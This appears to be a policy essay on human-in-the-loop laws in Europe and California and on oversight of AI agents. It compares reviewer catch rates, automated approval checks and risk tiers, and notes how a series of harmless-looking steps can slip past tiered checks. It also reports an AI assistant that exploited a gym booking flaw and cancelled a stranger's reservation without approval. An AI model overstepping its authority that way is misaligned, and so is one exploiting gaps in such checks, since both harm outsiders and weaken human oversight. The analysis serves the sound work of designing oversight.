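Human-in-the-loop laws in Europe and California rest partly on safety, and attachment to control explains little of what they require. Several also serve fairness. Their supporters want anyone who loses a job or is denied a loan or an operation to be able to argue with a person who can change the decision. More accurate software doesn't meet that need, so there would be a case for these rules even if machines made far fewer mistakes than people.

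### A test of purpose

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a law or binding rule that requires a person to make, approve or supervise an automated decision. If its purpose is safety, it should have four features:

1. It names a hazard that the human is there to prevent.
2. It requires the human to have the competence, time and authority to prevent it.
3. It rests on evidence that people in that position do prevent it.
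4. It would lapse if the machine proved safer without them.

If a rule rests on attachment to control, any human can fill the role and no evidence could end the rule. The attachment is to having some human decide, since the person affected doesn't make the decision under human or AI control. The two-pilot rule for airliners comes close to resting on safety, because the European regulator asks whether a smaller crew would be at least as safe.

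The fourth feature, the lack of a clause that would end the rule, is weak evidence of attachment to control unless the rule also accepts any human at all. Speed limits have no clause that ends them once cars brake better, and legislators change them when they see fit.

A rule can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to attachment. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that a human can play in an automated system, and only some of them concern errors. A person may be there to treat those affected with dignity, to take responsibility, to slow things down, or to keep a job.

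These purposes call for different rules. Dignity and the right to be heard require someone who listens before the decision becomes final. To contest a decision, a person needs to know the reasons for it and have access to a reviewer who can reverse it. Accountability requires somebody who answers for the result, though that could be the company rather than the employee who approved the decision. Almost any human is enough to protect jobs or slow a technology down, so rules with these two purposes are the easiest to mistake for attachment to control.

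### Europe's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

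The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In those settings a false match can lead to someone losing her freedom, so the exception is hard to explain if the rule is purely about safety.

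Neither article mentions time, unless "support" includes it, and that is a serious gap. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warned that simply adding a human doesn't ensure better outcomes. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes one of the EDPS's examples, in which advisers were allowed to override a system's classifications but often couldn't because of too much work, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation.

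Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors human overseers catch or how many good decisions they spoil. Human reviewers often lowered accuracy in experiments, so a law based on safety ought to require those measurements.

The Commission can take a use off the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk, and the oversight rules would then stop applying to it. The amount of oversight must also match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Someone attached to human control for its own sake would have little reason to accept either provision.

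None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was late technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. What counts as adequate oversight in practice is still largely unsettled.

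### The right not to be judged by software alone

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) instead gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank can let software alone reject a mortgage application only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the applicant's explicit consent. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

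The article itself names no hazard, but the regulation's preamble mentions refused credit and online recruitment, and calls for measures against errors and discrimination. The European Commission gave an older reason in 1992, when it defended a forerunner of this rule. It worried that officials would give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective answer and abdicate their own responsibility, a problem now called automation bias.

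Lawyers now often justify human-in-the-loop laws on grounds of dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that the rule protects a person from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision", an argument that applies whether or not the machine is right.

European guidelines, quoted in the AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, require the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, so a token gesture doesn't count. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, so a lender can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign off the result.

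Article 22 protects something that belongs to the individual, and it isn't mainly a safety rule. The exit condition shows this most clearly, because the applicant can waive the prohibition by consenting, but the bank can't escape it by proving that its software is more accurate. Safety rules normally work the other way round. An airline can't get permission to fly with one pilot by asking its passengers to agree, but it could if regulators accepted proof that one pilot was as safe.

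Britain has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The British regulator distinguishes this from human intervention, in which someone reviews an automated decision afterwards (ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*). The difference matters for the test because a later review can give someone a fair hearing about a loan but can't prevent a harm that has already happened.

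Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but its wording may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition into a permission and could make automated decisions the default in employment and credit. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition but adopted much the same reading of "necessary" as the Commission.

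National governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider Digital Omnibus package on 21 October 2026, but Parliament still had to agree its own before talks could begin, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. On Article 22, the Commission and the governments' compromise both focused on whether a person could have made the decision instead, not on whether that person would have decided better, which would be the obvious question if the article were about safety.

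### Doctors and insurers in California

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, regulates how health insurers use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may make that decision, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). The professional must be competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case. These qualifications for the human decision-maker are among the strictest in human-in-the-loop laws.

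The hazard is also clear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1120* (2024), concedes that AI can make decisions with an accuracy that "vastly exceeds human capabilities". But it warns that biased data contaminate many systems, that nobody can follow the reasoning, and that a biased result looks neutral because a computer produced it. A doctor can help with these problems only if she looks at the patient's case independently.

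Whether she does depends on how much time she spends, and the law sets no minimum. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, each denial had a qualified human in the loop. SB 1120 does require the reviewer to consider the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in a second, so its effect will depend on enforcement.

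The official description of the bill on the California State Senate's website refers to decisions that deny, delay or modify care. An insurer that wrongly approves an operation does the patient less obvious harm than one that wrongly refuses it, so concentrating on refusals makes sense if the aim is to protect patients. Legislators attached to human decisions as such would have worried just as much about approvals.

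The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored the bill. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping medical decisions for doctors, and those who treat patients also tend to earn more when insurers approve care. But earlier law already provided for competent licensed reviewers to decide these requests, according to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). SB 1120 mainly stops insurers from giving that job to software, and it makes no exception for software that proves fairer.

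### Driverless trucks and automated dismissals

California's legislators also tried to keep humans in self-driving trucks. In 2023 they passed Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a qualified safety operator on board any self-driving vehicle weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that regulators already had the powers they needed, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

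The vetoed bill had a better way to end its operator requirement than the laws now in force. The state's vehicle regulator would have reported to the legislature on the trucks' performance after at least five years of experience, and only then could the regulator have allowed them to run without an operator. But the report also had to cover employment in trucking, which would have been irrelevant to lifting the requirement if its purpose were purely safety. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, campaigned for the bill, and protecting jobs was plainly part of the bill's purpose.

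The safety argument for requiring a human operator was reasonable for heavy trucks in 2023, when they had almost no record of driving themselves on public roads. It would be much harder to make for Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix, which already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A law requiring an operator in those cars would need to rest on protecting jobs, slowing the technology down, or attachment to control.

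The EU has gone further than California on dismissals. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into their own law.

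The directive also protects the staff who oversee automated systems. They must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform can't punish them for doing so. That authority means little to an employee who expects to be fired for using it. The AI Act's two articles on oversight contain no such protection.

California's Senate Bill 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. When an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review other evidence too, such as the worker's file. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its notification requirements would burden even businesses that used harmless tools.

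Both texts are partly a response to a real hazard. An app may dismiss a courier for late deliveries because it has no data on a bridge closure, and a manager who listens to him can find out about it. But neither text exempts more accurate software, and their emphasis on explanation and review suggests that they rest at least as much on the right to be heard as on preventing such errors.

### Human control of weapons

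Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

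By the test, these statements look more like attachment to control than any of the laws do. They name no hazard, require nothing of the human and include no way for the requirement to end. But they are diplomacy rather than law, and the hazard is easy to identify. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Software that automatically launched a response might have started a nuclear war.

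A human in the loop doesn't always prevent such errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British jet for an incoming missile. The crew had very little time to question the computer's classification, and they fired, killing both airmen. How much a human can contribute depends on the time available. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making a similar point. He had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide to launch nuclear weapons, or that it shouldn't help intercept missiles when people have to act very quickly, and the hard cases are those between the two.

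Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person even if it would make fewer mistakes than a soldier. Their objection concerns the victim's dignity, so no accident record could settle it. Others worry about accountability, because a court can try a commander but not a program.

Governments may soon have to be more precise. At a United Nations conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text. It is still undecided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

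### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Hazard named | Requirements on the human | Exit condition | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (applies from December 2027 or August 2028) | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Competence, training, authority and support; time not mentioned | Partial: the Commission can take a use off the high-risk list | Mostly safety, on thin evidence |
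| GDPR, Article 22 (in force; changes under negotiation) | None in the article; errors and discrimination in the preamble | Authority and competence to change the decision, under official guidelines | Consent, a contract or a law, but not proof of accuracy | Dignity and contestability |
| California SB 1120 (in force since January 2025) | Wrongful denial of care, bias, opaque reasoning | Licence and clinical competence; no minimum time | None | Safety, with some professional interest |
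| California AB 316, self-driving trucks (vetoed in 2023) | Crashes of heavy vehicles | Qualified operator on board | Yes, after a report on safety and jobs | Safety and jobs |
| EU Platform Work Directive (national laws due by December 2026) | Unfair or mistaken dismissal | Competence, training, authority, protection from punishment | None | Right to be heard, accountability, some safety |
| California SB 7, dismissals (vetoed in 2025) | Unfair or mistaken dismissal | Must examine other evidence | None | Right to be heard, some safety |
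| US and Chinese statements on AI (2026, not binding) | None | None | None | Unclear; probably fear of accidental war, and accountability |

The "likely basis" column is a judgement about which reasons best fit each text. It can't show what individual legislators were thinking, and some may well feel uneasy about machines without a defensible reason.

### When the human takes the blame

A rule can have a sound purpose and still do harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its maker. After the Air France crash of 2009, one of her cases, much of the blame fell on the pilots, although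 automation had left them poorly prepared to fly by hand.

A crash in Arizona shows how this can work in court. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety operator at the wheel had been looking at her phone. Uber had set up the car so that its factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

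Uber's operator was at fault, since watching the road was her job. But people are known to struggle to stay alert when a machine rarely needs them, and Uber chose to rely on one person doing it for hours. A law that requires an operator in every truck could create many more jobs like hers. It needn't shift the blame onto the operators, though, if it also makes the company liable for what the system does.

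The legal scholar Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. He also argues that the policies give a false assurance of protection, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility.

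The experiments on human review support Green's first claim fairly well, at least where the machine is better at the task. The second claim is harder to establish because it depends on whether a government would have rejected a system if nobody had promised oversight. The claim is easy to believe when a welfare agency's software wrongly flags people for fraud. The agency can tell critics that a caseworker confirms every flag, and the critics then have to prove that the caseworkers don't really check. In 2025 the EDPS similarly warned that an organisation shouldn't use a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

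Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case. This would supply the evidence Article 14 lacks, but it would also slow the adoption of systems that work well.

### A right to a human decision

Green's evidence is less damaging when people defend human decisions on grounds other than accuracy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A juror decides knowing that she could one day be the defendant, which software can't be, however accurate its verdicts are.

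This argument works well for a criminal trial but is less convincing for a parking fine, where most people would probably prefer a quick, correct answer. It also assumes that the human imagines being in the other person's position, which a clerk with 200 files to get through may not do.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) focuses on the ability to challenge a decision. Someone who can see the reasons for a refusal and dispute them may correct a mistake, and is treated as a person whose account of events matters. A human reviewer helps, but so do a clear notice, access to the data and a deadline for the reply. Without these, she can't contest the decision effectively, whether a person or a machine made it.

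In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that a general right to a human decision is worth having, because human officials are also biased and often can't explain their decisions. He argues that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one made by a system that the state has properly tested and corrected.

The answer depends on whether a machine can wrong someone by making a correct decision about her. If it can't, Huq is right, and software should replace the human whenever it is better. If it can, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid that wrong, and the less accurate decisions may harm other people. For example, if a reviewer is moved by one applicant's story and gives her the last place on a training course, another applicant loses that place without having had a chance to tell their own story.

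People who defend the right on grounds of dignity can't accept a token human reviewer, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim hasn't heard the patient. Their argument requires the reviewer to have time and authority as much as the safety argument does, though the two sides disagree about what should happen when the software improves.

### What personal control has to do with it

A wish for personal control gives little support to most of these laws. Suppose software refuses a woman a mortgage, and the law requires a bank employee she has never met to approve the refusal. She still has no control over the decision, so the requirement doesn't give her what she wants if she likes making her own choices, or if she enjoys handling her own money or takes pride in it.

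Requiring a human in the loop may even make things worse. AI regulators emphasise both human autonomy and human oversight, as Gorny and colleagues observe, but the two can conflict. Their experiment with an overseer and the earlier coin-toss comparison both suggest that people can experience a human in the loop as one more person with power over them, although neither study involved a bank or a government.

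Surveys showing that people want another human to have control are more relevant. The hospital patients who wanted a doctor to have the final say lend some support to a law like SB 1120, but they were probably picturing a doctor who would examine them and answer their questions. The physician who reviews a claim for an insurer usually doesn't meet the patient.

The law comes closest to personal control where it gives the affected person something to do. Under Article 22, the mortgage applicant can refuse consent, give her own account and contest the result. She still doesn't make the decision, but these rights give her some influence over it, which a stranger's signature doesn't.

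## How should policy treat each reason for keeping control?

Lawmakers should require human review of AI agents where tests show that it prevents harm. Otherwise, they should let people choose whether to keep control, as long as their choice doesn't endanger others. A safety reason is a claim about results, so regulators can test it and drop the rule if the claim is wrong. Attachment to control is a preference, so it supports giving people a choice rather than imposing one on everyone.

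### What it costs to check an agent's work

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions for a company, and 50 of them are harmful and cost $200 each. Without review, the company loses $10,000.

An employee could spend 20 seconds looking at each action, which would cost about $2,220 at $40 an hour. If she catches 30 percent of the harmful actions, she prevents 15 of them and saves the company $3,000, for a net gain of about $780.

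Alternatively, software could rank the actions by risk, and she could spend a minute on each of the riskiest 500. That costs about $330. If those 500 include 30 of the harmful actions and she catches 70 percent of them, she prevents 21 and saves $4,200. The company gains about $3,870, five times as much, for less than a sixth of the work.

These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the company's net gain changes with them.

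| Assumption | Check all 10,000 | Check the riskiest 500 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | +$778 | +$3,867 |
| She catches 13.6% either way | −$862 | +$483 |
| She catches 5% either way | −$1,722 | −$33 |
| The ranking is no better than chance | +$778 | +$17 |
| Each harmful action costs $2,000 | +$27,778 | +$41,667 |

Checking every action is worthwhile only if she catches at least 22 percent of the harmful ones, while checking just the riskiest 500 is worthwhile if she catches at least about 6 percent. The two low catch rates in the table come from an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. They refused it 13.6 percent of the time overall, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a company's own staff may do better.

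The second method also depends on the ranking. It is better than checking everything only if the top 500 actions include at least eight of the 50 harmful ones, or at least 22 if each harmful action costs $20,000. Once each harmful action costs more than about $350, the company should do both, because a quick look at the other 9,500 actions would save more than it costs.

The example leaves out sound actions that she refuses by mistake. If each mistaken refusal costs $5 in delay, checking everything no longer saves money once she refuses about 1.6 percent of sound actions.

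Software can do much of the checking. In the same study, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, although Willison points out that this still lets 11 percent through. If the company's software did as well, the remaining harmful actions would cost about $1,100 in total, so a $2,220 human check of everything would cost more than it saved even if the employee caught every one. The testers also did little to make up for the software's gaps, refusing only six of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's check allowed.

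All of this assumes that the company pays for the harm. If its customers or strangers pay instead, the company has no financial reason to spend even $330 on review. This is the best argument for a legal rule, or for making the company liable.

### What a safety rule should require

The worked example suggests that a safety rule should focus review on actions that are risky or hard to undo, set standards for the reviewer, require the company to measure how many harmful actions the reviewer catches, and expire unless the evidence still supports it. Most of the laws that did poorly on the earlier test for mandates lack the last two provisions.

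Standards for reviewers should cover their workload as well as their qualifications. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, advises companies to make sure reviewers know the subject. Its example is someone who has an agent write software but can't judge whether the code is sound. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk, and suggests keeping some decisions for humans so that they stay able to judge the rest. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a budget and each request as using part of it. His finding that extra requests eventually make oversight worse comes from a model rather than from people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

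IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how fast they respond. Both are easy to measure but hard to interpret, since a high approval rate may only mean that the agent is usually right. Planting errors, which *Risks and Controls* also recommends, shows directly what share of them reviewers catch, but a company needs to plant a fair number for the result to be precise. If reviewers catch 30 percent, that figure could be off by 20 points with 20 planted errors and by nine points with 100.

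At the review date, the regulator should compare the results of software alone with those of software plus a reviewer, on the kinds of cases the rule covers. Under California's vetoed truck bill, the report would have come after at least five years. Two years seems long enough for agents because they change so quickly. The regulator should be as free to tighten the rule as to end it.

### Proposals for tiers of oversight

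Many proposals from 2025 and 2026 set tiers of oversight by risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) matches the human's role to the risk of a system's decisions. For agents, sorting individual actions by risk makes more sense, because the same agent may read a calendar one minute and make a payment the next.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) does this with three tiers. The agent can look things up freely within narrow permissions, and its lookups are logged. Medium-risk operations must pass automatic checks on the server. The owner must give fresh approval for payments, deletions, messages to outsiders, permission changes and software releases. IMDA's list is similar but adds unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal, and any limits the user sets. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's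 cyber-security agency and its partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for these criteria. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system for health care in which AI agents check each other's work and pass some cases to a clinician. In many of those cases, the agents were more than 90 percent confident but the risk to the patient was high. A rule that sent only uncertain cases to a human would have missed them.

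However, tiers can miss a risky series of actions if each step looks harmless. For example, an agent might look up customers' addresses, copy them into a document and then share it. *Agentic Accountability* calls this "tier laundering" and proposes checking the combined effect of a series of actions. It also applies its four tiers to 177 incidents. This is a useful test of whether the categories fit real cases, but it can't show that the tiers would have prevented the incidents.

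How many approval requests are too many is an open research question, according to *Authorization Architectures*. Approvals also delay work, which tempts companies to ask for fewer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests letting the agent continue with anything that doesn't depend on the pending decision. The traveller's agent could claim her refund while it waits for her to approve the new hotel.

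*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible if the agent has proved itself on the risky actions, since a thousand correct calendar entries are little evidence that it will handle payments reliably. Tiers of approval fit what we know about tired reviewers much better than approval of every step. But the case for tiers still rests mostly on reasoning about design, so regulators should require measured results before treating any particular set of them as safe.

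### Does attachment to control deserve legal weight?

A traveller may want to choose her own flight even if the agent would choose the same one. Making the choice is worth something to her, and economists normally count what people will pay for as part of their welfare. Sometimes people value doing the work itself. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which young professionals felt less accomplished when ChatGPT took the challenge out of their work, a loss that would not show up in a measure of the finished product.

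In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for her own good. Under this liberty argument, she may book a worse flight by hand, however little she values the choice.

However, much of what looks like attachment to control may be a mistake that people would correct. In the quiz experiment, people bet on themselves more out of overconfidence than out of a wish for control, and few Vanguard clients who handed over their money went back to managing it themselves. A law that protected their initial reluctance would have left them worse off.

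Telling people the facts doesn't always change their minds, though. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) told participants that the agents performed better at hiring and forecasting, but the participants still delegated too little. They may have valued deciding for themselves, or they may not have believed the information.

The law can make sure that each person sees honestly reported results and can try the agent without committing herself, and then respect what she decides. It doesn't have to work out which of these reasons applies to her. If she still prefers manual control, her freedom to refuse the agent deserves protection, but she isn't entitled to make other people refuse it too.

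*The Interposition Problem*, a proposal posted on a European Commission forum, goes much further. It would require companies to report how far their agents replace people in making decisions, which it treats as a harm. The figures might help researchers who study the loss of skills, but they would be a misleading measure of harm because they would include people who are happy with the change, such as a traveller who is glad to let an agent fill in refund forms.

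### A mandate or a choice?

In the lottery experiment, about 54 percent of people would pay to choose and 27 percent would pay not to. Suppose 100 people split the same way each have 100 euros at stake. At the average amounts offered, making everyone choose would be worth about 750 euros to the first group and would cost the second about 240. Letting each person decide whether to choose would preserve the first group's gain without imposing the second group's loss. The amounts may not carry over from lotteries to real purchases, but letting people decide still has an advantage as long as some want to choose and others want not to.

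There are several ways to offer the option.

| Arrangement | Someone who wants to decide | Someone who would rather delegate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Decides | Has to decide anyway | Ignores differences between people |
| Right to choose | Says so and decides | Says so and delegates | Everyone has to answer the question |
| Opt-out | Has to notice and object | Does nothing | People who never notice lose control |
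| Default of asking first | Does nothing | Has to change the setting | People may approve without reading |
| Price | Pays extra to decide | Pays less | Poorer people may lose the choice |

A right to choose works best for rare, important decisions, such as who manages a pension. An agent makes many small choices, and asking the user about each one becomes a nuisance, so a default that is easy to change works better for these.

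Charging people to avoid software is fair when deciding by hand costs the provider more and the service is a luxury. A travel company, for example, can reasonably charge for a human agent. But people can't do without a bank or hospital, so charging them to avoid software there would give wealthier customers a right that others lack.

### When one person's control endangers others

Driving is the hard case because someone who drives for pleasure can kill a cyclist who gets nothing from it. Suppose driverless cars were available everywhere and matched Waymo's record. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 0.2 more crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles than Waymo's cars do. That is one extra crash every 500 years for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, but 2,000 extra crashes a year for a million such drivers. Each driver could truthfully say that she adds almost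 no risk, but the victims' families would have an equally strong complaint.

Some of the victims would be the drivers themselves, who accepted the risk. The others didn't, so the driver can no longer rely on Mill's argument. But societies already let people impose small risks on others for fun, such as by taking a Sunday drive. Whether to allow a risk depends on how large it is and how much people would have to give up to avoid it.

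Lawmakers should therefore start with the measure that takes away the least control. A car could let its driver steer and intervene only just before a crash, as the F-16's system does. If tests showed that this prevented most of the extra injuries, a ban would be hard to justify. Next, insurers or the state could charge manual drivers for the remaining risk, although no payment makes up for a death. Cities could then close their busiest streets to manual driving and leave mountain roads open.

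A general ban on manual driving would need proof that driverless cars are safer on the roads and in the weather the ban covers. The cars would also have to be affordable, since a farm worker who can't buy one would lose her job. Neither condition is met yet outside a few cities, and even there the cars may not be affordable. If both conditions are met, enjoyment alone won't justify exposing other people to a much higher risk.

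### When one person's agent harms others

Delegation can also hurt people who never agreed to it. In August 2026, Australian media reported that a man had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that users could cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list. ASD (2026) reports that the man hadn't explicitly approved this and that the assistant couldn't undo it.

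ASD advises people to keep a human in the loop, particularly where an agent may affect other users. This would help if the user is considerate. But the user gains when the stranger loses her place, so he can't be relied on to protect her interests. Even if he reads every request, he may approve the one that displaces her.

Protection for outsiders therefore shouldn't depend on the user's consent. Anthropic's automated check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere, but users can switch to another mode. For actions that take something from a stranger, developers should build limits that the user can't remove. The gym should also have fixed its booking system.

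When those limits fail, it seems right for the developer to pay for the harm unless the user asked for the harmful action, because the developer can correct the behaviour for all its users at once. Liability would also give the developer a financial reason to pay for checks, which it lacked in the worked example. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that even an agent managed according to all ten of its principles could harm uninvolved people, and it calls for more research on this.

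### A right of appeal

People who want accountability or a fair hearing often don't need a human to approve every step. Suppose the 10,000 actions are decisions about customers, and 2 percent of the customers appeal. A company could spend 15 minutes on each appeal in 50 hours, while checking every decision for 20 seconds would take about 56 hours. Customers who object would also get a proper hearing, rather than a brief check they never know about.

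To contest a decision, the customer needs notice, reasons and a reviewer who can reverse it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of the main elements of some decisions. ASD recommends that organisations assign responsibility for an agent's errors in advance, so the customer doesn't have to work out whether to blame the software, its developer or an employee.

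Many people with good cases never appeal, because they are ill, busy or resigned, so the company should also audit a random sample of decisions that nobody contested. Appeals also come too late to prevent some harms. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that review afterwards isn't enough when an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. So a competent human should look at the case before an insurer's refusal of an urgent operation takes effect.

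### Who should set the default for AI agents?

At present, developers mostly set the default and can change it quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the programming agent's default of asking before each action as "purposefully conservative". By August, the company was replacing that default with the automated check.

Anthropic's evidence favours the change. Besides the study with testers, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users had picked their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic has a stake in the result, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

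Developers know their agents best, so they should propose the default setting, but they shouldn't be the only judges of whether it is safe. They should have to publish the results of an independent test before loosening it. Users should always be free to tighten the setting. They should be free to loosen it where only they bear the risk, but not for irreversible actions that affect other people. The agent shouldn't make this decision. ASD's guidance leaves it to designers or operators, but doesn't specify whether a checking program sold with the agent counts as part of the agent.

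Tencent's programming agent, which IMDA describes, has reasonable defaults. It reads files without asking, but in each session it requests approval before changing them. It explains complicated commands in plain language, and users can relax the rules for low-risk projects. If a command looks suspicious, the agent asks again even when the user has approved that kind of command before.

### Different cultures, shared standards

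Official policies on agents differ less between countries than survey answers do. People in China say they are more willing than western Europeans to delegate to AI. Yet three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines in May 2026 that give users the final say over what their agents do (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). The guidelines distinguish between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Agents in sensitive sectors may face testing and product recalls, while office and entertainment agents rely more on self-assessment.

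This leaves room for international standards on things that shouldn't vary with taste, such as a stop button that the agent can't disable, a common format for logs, and limits on harming outsiders, since an agent in one country can cancel a booking in another. Geopolitechs warns that China and the United States may develop incompatible systems. A hotel might then be unable to check whether a foreign guest had approved her agent's booking.

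Countries don't need an international standard for how often an agent consults its own user. They probably don't need national standards either, because people within a country differ a great deal and there is only weak evidence that culture causes the differences between countries. For example, a Swede who wants to delegate everything shouldn't be held to a setting chosen for the average Swede.

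### When firms call a safety concern attachment

A company that wants to remove a human check can abuse the distinction between safety and attachment by saying that its critics are just attached to control. The argument is tempting because it is sometimes true. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that making people approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", as quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The evidence on tired reviewers supports this, but it doesn't support removing approval for the few actions that could do lasting damage. A company that sells agents has an interest in blurring the difference between ending approval for every action and ending it for those few.

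Professions with jobs to protect have the opposite temptation. Regulators shouldn't try to settle either kind of dispute by guessing at motives.

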